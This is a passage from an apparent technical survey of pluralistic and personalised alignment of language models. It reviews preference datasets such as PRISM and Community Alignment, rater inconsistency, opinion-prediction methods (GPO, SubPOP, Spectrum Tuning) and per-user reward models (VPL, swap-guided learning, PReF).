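
The ranking of models depended on who did the rating. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this variation is probably noise, because random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% by chance.

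### Nobody can choose an answer that isn't there

PRISM collected the models' default answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked whether such answers differ enough for people to express their preferences. They began with a YouGov survey of 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

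Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a funny wedding toast, with four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Llama 3.3. For most prompts, the opposite values came from one of two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

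People within each country were spread widely across both scales, and the five countries looked similar. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nearly all gave secular and self-expressive answers in English. Zhang and colleagues calculate that these answers fit only 41% of people's preferences. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

The survey probably overstates how much more people vary than models. Americans picked Llama's default answer 61% of the time, and the main analysis leaves those choices out. If the prompts were split evenly between the scales, the average American has only about three scored choices on each scale. Averages of three choices would vary widely between people even if everyone chose at random, whereas each model's score averages over every prompt.

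The evidence that models repeat themselves is stronger. When a model answered the same prompt four times, at least one answer expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and survival values 30%. Zhang and colleagues also sent GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times. All four replies began "Of course!" and most just asked what was on the user's mind.

Now take two users who send that message, one hoping for a push to start work and the other hoping to be left in peace to chat. Let $t$ measure how hard a reply pushes, from 0 to 1. The first user scores replies at $3t$ and the second at $-3t$. If all four replies have $t = 0.1$, the Bradley–Terry model gives the same chance of preferring one to another for both users:

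$$\sigma\big(3(0.1-0.1)\big) = \sigma\big(-3(0.1-0.1)\big) = 0.5$$

A fifth reply, suggesting five minutes of work before any chatting, might have $t = 0.9$. The first user would have a 92% chance of preferring it to any of the original four, and the second an 8% chance. But even a thousand comparisons among the original four would not reveal this difference.

### Making the answers differ on purpose

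As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely. They do this by asking one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". With this prompt, GPT-4o's responses to the procrastination message included an offer to talk through the task, a suggestion to try it for five minutes, and a defence of conversation as valuable in itself. Across models, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

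They tested the effect on training with PRISM's prompts. A GPT-4o judge chose the answer that best expressed a given value, and developers' usual methods then trained a model on those choices. The same judge compared the tuned model with the original. These are the win rates, in per cent, for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on example answers and then with DPO:

| Value to learn | Repeated answers from one model | PRISM's original answers from 21 models | Deliberately varied answers from one model |
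|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| Traditional | 48.9 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
| Self-expression | 67.6 | 63.2 | 95.8 |
| Survival | 50.9 | 61.6 | 80.8 |

The judge labelled every set by the same standard, so differences between human raters can't explain the gaps. The choice of answers matters a great deal, and drawing on 21 models barely helps if they all write alike. Putting ten chosen answers in the prompt, without any training, worked well only for self-expression. The results cover only two value scales, and a model asked for "diverse values" may still leave out the answer a particular user wants.

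Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment. Paid annotators in the same five countries chose their favourite of four answers to both preset prompts and prompts they wrote themselves.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
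| What each person records | A score for every answer | The favourite answer |

At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can see how they disagree. PRISM rarely allows this comparison because its participants wrote their own prompts. But *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that PRISM's scores show how much a person prefers one answer to another, while Community Alignment doesn't show how a person would rank the three rejected answers. Four PRISM scores therefore yield up to six preference pairs, and one Community Alignment choice yields three.

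### How much demographic labels explain

Neither dataset supports a single figure for the share of disagreement that demographics explain, and that share depends heavily on the kind of question. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to predict which of five countries a person came from, using their answers to an international values survey. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Country therefore matters a lot when people are asked directly about moral and social values, but it mattered little for the everyday prompts in the YouGov survey, such as requests for travel tips.

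*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, tested whether a model can use demographic labels. Two years after the original study, it brought back 530 participants to talk to four models without knowing which was which. Models given a description of the participant's demographics averaged a rating of 52 out of 100, while a model tuned on participants' own past ratings averaged 65. Shorter replies explain part of the prompted models' lower ratings, so the result is weak evidence about demographics themselves, but it gives no reason to think that labels can replace a person's own feedback.

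Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define a population and check how well a model serves it, without assuming that its members share a viewpoint. Narrower groups describe people more closely but soon become too small. Dividing PRISM's 300 American participants by two genders, four age bands and three ethnic groups would leave about twelve people per group on average.

### Disagreement with others and with oneself

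Two people may rate an answer differently because their tastes differ, or because each person's ratings vary from day to day. Only the first kind of disagreement is useful for personalisation. The most direct way to tell the two kinds apart is to have the same person judge the same thing twice.

Some PRISM participants happened to rate the same reply more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues used these repeats to check whether ratings reflect real preferences in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). One participant said "Hello" on three occasions, received the same greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 exact repeats whose ratings differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of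 them and formed a preference on the spot in 14. Some of the differences may instead arise because participants rated replies side by side, and a greeting can look worse next to a better one.

It is harder to say how common such inconsistency is. Ghafouri and colleagues report gaps of 15 points or more in 136 of 683 near-identical pairs (20%), but an average gap of 24 points over all the pairs. For both figures to be right, that 20% would have to differ by about 60 points on average, far more than the 35-point average among the exact repeats.

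They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing in different words, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't avoid it by screening raters for those traits.

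PRISM-X provides a cleaner test because participants rated four conversations and then ranked them in the same sitting. Their top-rated conversation was also their top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials. A model that predicts someone's favourite 65% of the time on this task would therefore predict it nearly as well as that person's own ratings do. People's general wishes were much steadier. When shown the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% said it still reflected their preferences.

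### Do individual differences help prediction?

If individual tastes are stable, knowing who made a choice should help predict that person's next one. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested this on both datasets in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They fitted a reward function with one part shared by all users and another specific to each user, then removed the individual part to see how much accuracy fell.

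On Community Alignment, the full version correctly predicted about 67% of new preference pairs, compared with 64% for a ready-made reward model. Removing the individual part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The median user in the sample had 225 preference pairs, and the individual part didn't help even the 37 users with at least 250. For users who were new to the model, fitting an individual part to five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points because it mostly fitted noise. Individual fitting didn't help on PRISM either.

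People may still want different things. Eldagla and colleagues tested their method on invented users with opposite tastes, and a user's own reward function beat another user's by 40 percentage points. When they added an artificial preference to PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The few labels PRISM has per person are therefore enough to detect a strong, simple taste, but real tastes may be weaker or change with the subject. The method also relies on an existing reward model's numerical summary of each answer, which may omit the qualities that people disagree about.

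In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues tested two models with returning participants. One was tuned on everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a short numerical description of each person. Participants chose the individual version's first reply 31.8% of the time, the pooled version's 28.5% and an untuned model's 22.0%. After full conversations, they rated the individual version only about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one. Most of the benefit came from training on a varied group of people, and learning about each person added a little more.

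### Whom the raters represent, and what their choices mean

PRISM and Community Alignment have diverse raters, but not representative samples. PRISM's participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated, and more than 40% of them come from the UK and US. Community Alignment required some English from annotators in every country, and people over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. Zhang and colleagues selected smaller groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance education. In the balanced American group, 77% had at least completed post-secondary education. Both datasets are valuable for testing whether a method can learn from people who disagree, but they can't show what share of Indians or Americans would prefer a given answer. The YouGov survey is better suited to that, though only for its 60 prompts.

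With PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues tried to combine representative samples with large-scale training data. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the values survey, chosen to match the population by sex, age and education. Language models turned each respondent's answers into everyday dilemmas with a preferred and a rejected response, about 500,000 in total. Llama models tuned on one country's data moved closer to independent measures of that country's values, and evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan found the tuned models' answers more typical of their countries. However, the respondents never saw the responses, so every label is a language model's prediction of what they would have chosen.

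Even a real person's choice may not be a considered judgement. In PRISM-X, every extra 100 characters in an opening reply raised its odds of being chosen by 57%. Among conversations of similar length, ratings also rose with sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). Tuning on participants' past ratings made the models more sycophantic. In Community Alignment, annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing, so for those choices a researcher can at least see whether someone preferred an answer for its careful advice or its friendly tone.

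## Group Preference Optimization: predicting a group's opinions from a few survey answers

PRISM and Community Alignment record individual choices between chatbot answers, but neither shows what a whole population thinks. Opinion polls have measured this for decades, using samples chosen to represent each country or group. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) used polls to test GPO, a few-shot method that uses a few of a group's answers to predict how it will answer new questions. For example, someone with 15 poll results from Nigeria could use GPO to estimate how Nigerians would answer hundreds of other questions.

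### Two collections of survey questions

The tests use two public datasets. One is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center polls of Americans. It records how 60 demographic groups answered each question. On most topics, the nine language models they tested were about as far from US public opinion as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. One OpenAI model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Telling a model which group to answer for brought its answers only slightly closer to that group's.

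Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did the same for countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. An Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring its answers closer to those of people who speak those languages.

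Santurkar and colleagues designed OpinionQA to find whose views a model misses, and warned developers against optimising for it indiscriminately. Some groups hold views that a chatbot shouldn't copy.

### How GPO works

GPO leaves the language model unchanged. It adds a small, separate transformer, the kind of neural network from which developers build language models, and trains it only to predict a group's answers. Training works as follows:

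1. Run a question and one possible answer through the language model, and average its internal numbers over all the tokens. This gives an embedding, $x$, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. Pair the embedding with $y$, the share of the group that chose that answer. A question with four answers gives four pairs, whose shares add up to one.
3. Pick a training group at random and split its questions into context and targets. Give the transformer the complete context pairs, and the target embeddings with a zero in place of each share.
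4. Have the transformer predict the missing shares, adjust it to reduce the loss, and repeat with another group and another split.

With $m$ context pairs out of $n$, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\,(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_m,y_m)\big)\right]$$

where $g$ is the group and $\theta$ stands for the small transformer's parameters. The loss is low when the transformer gives high probability to the shares that the survey actually found. (Zhao and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, although their algorithm minimises it.) This is meta-learning with each group as one exercise. For a new group, a developer supplies the known answers as context and reads off the predictions, with no further training.

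GPO's small transformer omits the position codes that language models attach to every token to track word order. Survey results have no order, and without the codes, shuffling the context can't change a prediction. But the transformer also couldn't match separate answer and share tokens without codes, so GPO joins each embedding and its share into a single token.

GPO also predicts each target item from the context alone, because its formula treats the missing shares as independent once the context is known. The forecast for a question about guns therefore doesn't depend on whether someone also wanted a forecast about taxes, and an error in one can't affect the other. Omitting position codes and predicting the targets independently both seem to help. An ordinary transformer, which uses position codes and makes predictions one after another, scored 0.77–0.78 out of 1 for closeness to the real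 answers, while GPO scored 0.80–0.82.

### Measuring the match

That score is the alignment score, and its formula depends on the kind of question. Most answers in OpinionQA have a natural order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". If everyone in a group says "a great deal", a model that predicts "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that predicts "not at all". Zhao and colleagues therefore follow Santurkar and colleagues in using the Wasserstein distance, $WD$, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability has to move and how many steps it moves. For a question with $N$ answers,

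$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{WD(P,Q)}{N-1}$$

averaged over all questions. In the example, the first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.

Answers in GlobalOpinionQA often have no order, so its score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. This compares both distributions with their average, $M$:

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)}$$

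Some researchers leave out the square root and report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which makes the same error look smaller. Wu and Bodhwani ask authors to state which measure they use.

Whatever the formula, an alignment score computed over a whole population can hide errors about the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one half of a population and 20% of the other half choose option A, while a model predicts the reverse. The errors cancel across the population, so the model gets a perfect alignment score of 1. With two answers, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the predicted and actual shares, so the model's score for each half is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. Predicting 50% for both halves, which requires no information about how they differ, would score 0.7 for each. Zhao and colleagues score each group separately before averaging, so a reversal like this would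 lower their average score.

### The tests

Zhao and colleagues used 22 US groups and 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA, and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA. They trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest. The embeddings came from Alpaca 7B, which was tuned on example instructions, and Llama 2 13B chat, which had also gone through extensive preference training. For each new group, GPO received 15 context examples with Alpaca and 20 with Llama.

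The simplest baselines were a uniform guess, the language model's default answers, and its answers when told the group's name. Another baseline put the group's known answers in the prompt, but on OpinionQA this worked worse than giving the model no information about the group. Two more retrained the language model on the new group's few answers, either to give answers or to act as a reward model. The strongest baseline overall was in-context fine-tuning. It adds a few parameters to the language model and trains them across many groups, so that the model learns to use examples in its prompt.

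GPO had the highest alignment scores on both datasets, beating the best baseline by an average of 7.1% for the US groups and 8.4% for the countries. In-context fine-tuning took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO. GPO can also treat a single person as a group. Given 12 of a person's 30 answers on a topic, it predicted the other 18 more accurately than the baselines did.

The comparison with in-context fine-tuning is fair because both methods learned from the same training groups, but most of the other baselines saw only the new group's 15 or 20 answers. Although the test groups were new, GPO had apparently been trained on the same questions, since all the groups had answered them and Zhao and colleagues describe no held-out set. GPO could therefore learn how other groups answered each question before predicting the new group's answer. The US groups also overlap, since a woman who votes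 Democrat counts as both a woman and a Democrat. The comparison lacks an obvious baseline that predicts the average of the training groups' answers. Without it, one can't tell how much of GPO's high score, 0.92–0.95 on OpinionQA with Alpaca, comes from adapting to the new group.

Multiple-choice questions also don't test a chatbot's main task, which is writing longer responses. Zhao and colleagues describe how a language model could write several responses and GPO could pick the one it predicts the group would like best, but they didn't try it. All their data were in English. A group's opinions may also be a poor guide to the answers its members want. For example, someone who opposes a tax may still want a chatbot to explain the case for it. Few-shot preference optimisation later dealt with open-ended answers directly.

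### Do group labels invite stereotypes?

Predicting opinions by group can easily turn into stereotyping. Durmus and colleagues asked their model how a Russian would answer whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a 73.9% probability, though only about 31% of Russians chose that answer, and gave "morally acceptable" 0.5%, though 42.1% of Russians chose it. Yet across all the questions, naming Russia did bring the model closer to Russian opinion, so a model can have a better average score and still give stereotyped answers to some questions.

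GPO avoids part of this problem because it works from the group's answers and doesn't need the group's name. It also predicts a spread of opinion without assuming that every member agrees. When Zhao and colleagues added an embedding of the group's description, alignment on OpinionQA fell from 0.92–0.95 to 0.90–0.93. They suspect that the small transformer lacks the world knowledge to use a label it hasn't seen before.

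Prompting a language model with a label is riskier. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares simulated people with respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real respondents' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. This share can rise even if the gap between groups stays the same. If the spread of answers within each group fell to a third, a label that explained 10% of the variation would explain 50%. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was too large, and the spread within each party was also too small, in one case less than half the human level.

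Other studies found the opposite problem, that models understate the differences between groups. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that models given a respondent's profile missed 55% of the real differences between groups, and that the median model's differences were about a fifth of their true size. On one question, Black and White respondents differed by 17 percentage points, but seven of eleven models put them within five points of each other. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing the whole demographic identity in a prompt changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error.

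These results are easier to reconcile if models treat different labels differently. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) tested eight models against real subgroups in 15 Pew polls. When a prompt gave two characteristics, one of them alone explained the model's answers better than the two combined in 75–82% of subgroups, whereas both characteristics affect real people's answers. The models systematically discarded race and religion, which are the strongest influences on real opinion. A prompt describing a Black Republican might therefore produce the answers of an exaggerated Republican, with race making no difference.

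In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) represent variation within each demographic group by having a model generate several perspectives for it. This cut the Jensen–Shannon distance from real opinion by 8.4–26.4% compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines several specialised models.

Demographic groups may be the wrong groups for predicting what one person thinks. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that grouping people by demographics added no significant predictive power. A 2025 doctoral thesis, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, instead grouped people by the values that seemed to underlie their judgements, and these clusters were far more predictive than demographic groupings of the same size.

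### SubPOP: predicting from a label alone

A pollster planning a new survey may have no answers from the group at all. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, dealt with this case by training on many more questions. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 records of how a particular group answered a particular question. The language model receives the question and the group's label, and training reduces the gap between its predicted shares and the real ones:

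$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}_{q,g}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{people}}(\cdot \mid q,g)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q,g)\big)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question and $g$ is the group. The KL divergence in this direction heavily penalises a model that gives little probability to an answer many people chose. Training only on each group's most popular answer worked much less well.

These tests used new questions, unlike the GPO tests. For the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the average distance from real opinion on OpinionQA fell from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094. Uniform guessing gave 0.178. Sampling error alone gives about 0.031, so considerable error remained. Suh and colleagues report reductions of 32–46% over the best baselines, but the distances they list for their four models give 32–40%. The models also improved by about 40% on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different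 organisation runs.

Suh and colleagues tested whether training on surveys had merely moved every prediction towards average American opinion. They asked the model for one education group's answers and compared them with another group's real answers. After training, the mismatch was larger when the two groups' levels of education were further apart, as it is among real people. The model did not show this pattern before training. Four of the six education groups were absent from the training data, so the model had learned something general about how opinion varies with education. This is better evidence of steering than a high average score. Suh and colleagues left combinations of characteristics for later work, though Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that prompted models do badly on them.

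GPO suits a new group that has answered some survey questions, even if it has no label, while SubPOP suits a group that has a label but no answers. Suh and colleagues didn't compare the two methods directly.

### What instruction tuning does to the spread of answers

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 13B chat by default matched public opinion less well than a guess that gave every answer equal probability. Suh and colleagues also got worse results when they started from a chat model, which tended to put most of its probability on one answer. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in three newer model families by comparing pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, with the instruction-tuned versions that developers release as assistants.

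One set of tests measured steerability, or how well a model uses examples in its prompt to adapt to an unfamiliar person or task. In a typical test, the model predicted someone's next survey answer from their earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, also with examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. The tuned models could still use examples, but had trouble when the examples contradicted what they would otherwise have predicted.

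Instruction tuning also made the models' distributions of answers less realistic on all seven datasets tested. These are the Jensen–Shannon divergences from real answers on GlobalOpinionQA, where lower is better:

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

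Spectrum Tuning, the remedy in the last column, starts from the pretrained model. Each training sequence usually describes a person or task and then gives many examples in random order, such as one person's answers to a series of questions. Only the answers count towards the loss. The model has only the description when it predicts the first answer, so it does best by matching the distribution of real answers. For later answers, it can also learn from the earlier ones. This resembles GPO, but the language model itself learns from the examples, and it can handle free text as well as fixed options.

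Across the seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning matched real distributions better than the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons and worse in one. On steerability, it mostly just kept up with the pretrained model. Even with up to 21 of a person's other answers as examples, the Spectrum-tuned models correctly predicted only 42–44% of answers to the World Values Survey, compared with 39–41% for the instruction-tuned versions.

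The method's models also often failed to follow requests such as "in five words", and they generally did worse than instruction-tuned models on standard tests. A research team simulating a survey might accept these weaknesses, but they would probably bother a customer who wants a one-sentence answer.

### Keeping countries as different as they really are

A model can come close to every country's opinions and still get the differences between countries wrong. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure this separately. For each question, they average the countries' distributions of answers, $\bar p_q$, and calculate how far each country, $p_{c,q}$, lies from that average:

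$$CD = \frac{1}{|Q||C|}\sum_{q}\sum_{c} D_{JS}\big(p_{c,q}\,\|\,\bar p_q\big), \qquad \text{CDP} = \frac{CD_{\text{model}}}{CD_{\text{people}}}$$

$D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the sums run over all questions and countries. A CDP below 100% means the model understates the differences, and one above 100% means it exaggerates them.

They simulated 300 people per country with each of four open-weight models, using six questions from the World Values Survey and a personality test. When the prompt gave only the person's country, CDP ranged from 184% to 501%. When it gave a long invented profile of personality, beliefs and lifestyle, CDP fell to between 14% and 59%. But the long profiles usually came closest to each country's real answers on the standard measures, so a researcher relying on these measures would have picked the method that removed the most difference.

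The standard measures miss this because real differences between countries are small compared with the models' other errors. When Chae and colleagues moved every country in real survey data 20% of the way towards the average, only 62% of the original divergence remained, but the change amounted to just 0.5% of a typical model's error. The 62% is close to $0.8^2 = 0.64$ because divergence grows roughly with the square of the differences. A CDP of 25% therefore means that the differences are about half their real size, and 400% means that they are about double.

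The long profiles may have reduced the differences between countries partly because Chae and colleagues drew the profiles' details without regard to country. An Indian and an Argentine were equally likely to get any given belief, so the models may have contributed less to the loss of differences. CDP also ignores the direction of differences. In the example with the two halves of a population, the model that reversed them would score exactly 100%, since each half is still the right distance from the average. Chae and colleagues suggest also checking whether the model puts the countries in the right order.

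## Variational preference learning and reward factorisation: a short numerical description of each user

GPO predicts answers to survey questions, but personalising a chatbot requires predicting which of two longer responses a particular user would prefer. One way to do this is to give the reward model a short list of numbers (a vector) that describes the user, along with the prompt and the response. Developers train the model on many people's preference pairs, then work out a new user's vector from a handful of that person's choices.

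### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. The first, an encoder, turns a user's preference pairs into a vector $z$. The second is a reward model that takes $z$ as an input. The encoder works as follows:

1. A language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding.
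2. A small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses into one summary of that choice.
3. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each summary, combines them into a mean and a standard deviation for every number in $z$.
4. The method draws $z$ at random from the bell curves that these means and standard deviations define.

The standard deviations represent uncertainty about the user. Distributional preference learning also uses bell curves, but its bell curves describe a response's score, and it includes no description of the person asking.

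The reward model then follows a conditional version of the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,z) - r(x,y_2,z)\big)$$

Two customers with different vectors can therefore get opposite predictions for the same two answers about sleep.

Nobody observes $z$, so the exact probability of a user's choices is an average over every possible vector, which is too expensive to compute. Variational methods instead optimise a bound on it. Written as a loss for one user $u$ with choices $D_u$, the bound has two terms:

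$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c,z) - r(x,y_r,z)\big)\Big] + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the usual reward model loss, using a vector drawn from the encoder's output $q$. The second penalises the encoder for moving $q$ away from a standard bell curve $p(z)$, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. For each number in $z$, the KL divergence is 0 if the output matches the bell curve and about 0.82 if it has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Moving away from the bell curve therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the penalty. This discourages the encoder from memorising individual users and keeps similar users' vectors close together.

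A further problem appears when developers use these rewards to train a policy for many users at once. Preference pairs don't fix the scale of the scores, and Poddar and colleagues found that different vectors produced rewards of very different sizes. If one customer's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 50, training will mostly serve the second. Their fix replaces each raw score with the average chance that this user would prefer the response to others in the data:

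$$\tilde r(x,y,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y,z) - r(x,y',z)\big)\big]$$

The new score always lies between 0 and 1. It is in effect a Borda count with a single voter, so it also loses information about how strongly each customer feels.

Poddar and colleagues tested the complete method, including the rescaling, on simulated robots that had to find a user's preferred spot in a maze or put objects where the user wanted them. Their language experiments tested only the reward model. In one, two invented users agreed on the best and worst of four pets but disagreed about the middle two. On the disputed pairs, a small reward model using VPL was right 100% of the time, compared with 63% for an ordinary one. In a harder test, some invented users cared only about helpfulness and others only about honesty. With Llama 2 7B, VPL was 76% accurate and the ordinary model 47%. With four types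 of user and the smaller model, VPL was 61% accurate and the ordinary model 53%.

These tests favour the method. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all the invented users agreed, so an ordinary reward model had almost nothing to learn. They also showed the encoder each user's choices on pairs drawn from the same small, fixed set. VPL does tolerate some errors, since it still beat the alternatives when a quarter of the labels the encoder saw for a user were wrong.

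### When the reward model ignores the vector

VPL can fail without any obvious sign, in a way statisticians call posterior collapse. The reward model already receives the whole prompt and response, which is often enough to predict most choices fairly well. If the vectors are noisy early in training, the reward model may learn to ignore them. Encoding information about the user then increases the penalty without improving predictions, so the encoder outputs the same standard bell curve for everyone, and the result is an ordinary reward model with an unused input.

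Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, detected collapse in VPL by creating an opposite of each user, swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every pair. When VPL had not collapsed, the encoder gave the opposite user a vector with the signs of its means reversed and about the same uncertainty. In a collapsed run, both users got the same vector. With four types of user, VPL collapsed at all three penalty sizes tested, on both models.

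Their repair, swap-guided preference learning, makes the mirror image part of the training. If $\mu$ is the vector of means, $\ell$ holds the logarithms of the variances, and $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ belong to the opposite user, the extra loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu')\big) + \eta\,\tfrac12\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell')\big)$$

where $\cos$ measures whether two vectors point the same way and $\eta$ balances the two parts. The first part is 0 if the means point in opposite directions and 1 if they are identical, so an encoder that gives everyone the same vector can no longer avoid a cost. Kim and Kim also let $z$ take more complicated shapes than a bell curve. Information that reverses when the choices are swapped shifts the shape, and information that stays the same stretches it. A last component gives the vector more influence on the score when it carries a strong signal about the user.

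The table shows how often each method predicted invented users' choices correctly, in per cent:

| Users | Llama model | Ordinary reward model | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, pets | 3B | 57.5 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Two types, pets | 8B | 60.7 | 75.3 | 100.0 |
| Helpfulness or honesty | 3B | 62.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| Helpfulness or honesty | 8B | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| Four types | 3B | 57.1 | 57.0 | 61.6 |
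| Four types | 8B | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

The repair adds less than 2% to training time and clearly helps with four types, but the middle rows show that preventing collapse isn't enough. In those runs, about 90% of the numbers in VPL's vectors varied between users, yet VPL predicted no better than the ordinary model, and the repaired version gained only about a point. These results aren't directly comparable with Poddar and colleagues' because the ordinary model scored far higher here than in their version of the helpfulness and honesty test.

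### PReF: rewards as weighted sums

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use a simpler structure. Their method, PReF, assumes that everyone judges responses by the same few qualities and differs only in how much each quality matters. It learns a set of base functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_J$, which score every response in the same way for all users, and gives each user $u$ a weight for each function:

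$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

Suppose there are two base functions. The long sleep plan scores (0.9, 0.2) on them and the single sentence scores (0.3, 0.8). A customer with weights (2, −1) then values the responses at

$$2(0.9) - 0.2 = 1.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2(0.3) - 0.8 = -0.2$$

The plan scores 1.8 points higher than the sentence, and $\sigma(1.8)$ is about 0.86, so this customer has an 86% chance of preferring the plan. A customer with weights (−1, 2) would value the plan at −0.5 and the sentence at 1.3, so they would have only a 14% chance of preferring the plan.

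Learning the base functions and the weights together is unstable, because each depends on the other and training can settle on a poor combination. PReF therefore starts by putting users' preferences in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. It gets initial estimates of the functions and weights using singular value decomposition, which approximates a large table with a few underlying patterns. Ordinary training then refines these estimates, with a penalty on large user weights. Without the decomposition and the penalty, results varied much more between runs.

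The table works only if several people judge the same pairs, which is rare in PRISM. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models play PRISM's participants and supply 50 judgements per prompt.

Once the base functions are fixed, finding a new user's weights is an ordinary logistic regression with a few unknowns. Using more than six base functions brought little improvement on the PRISM data. The language model also stays fixed. It can generate several responses and return the one with the highest score for this user, or use the scores to guide its word choice as it writes.

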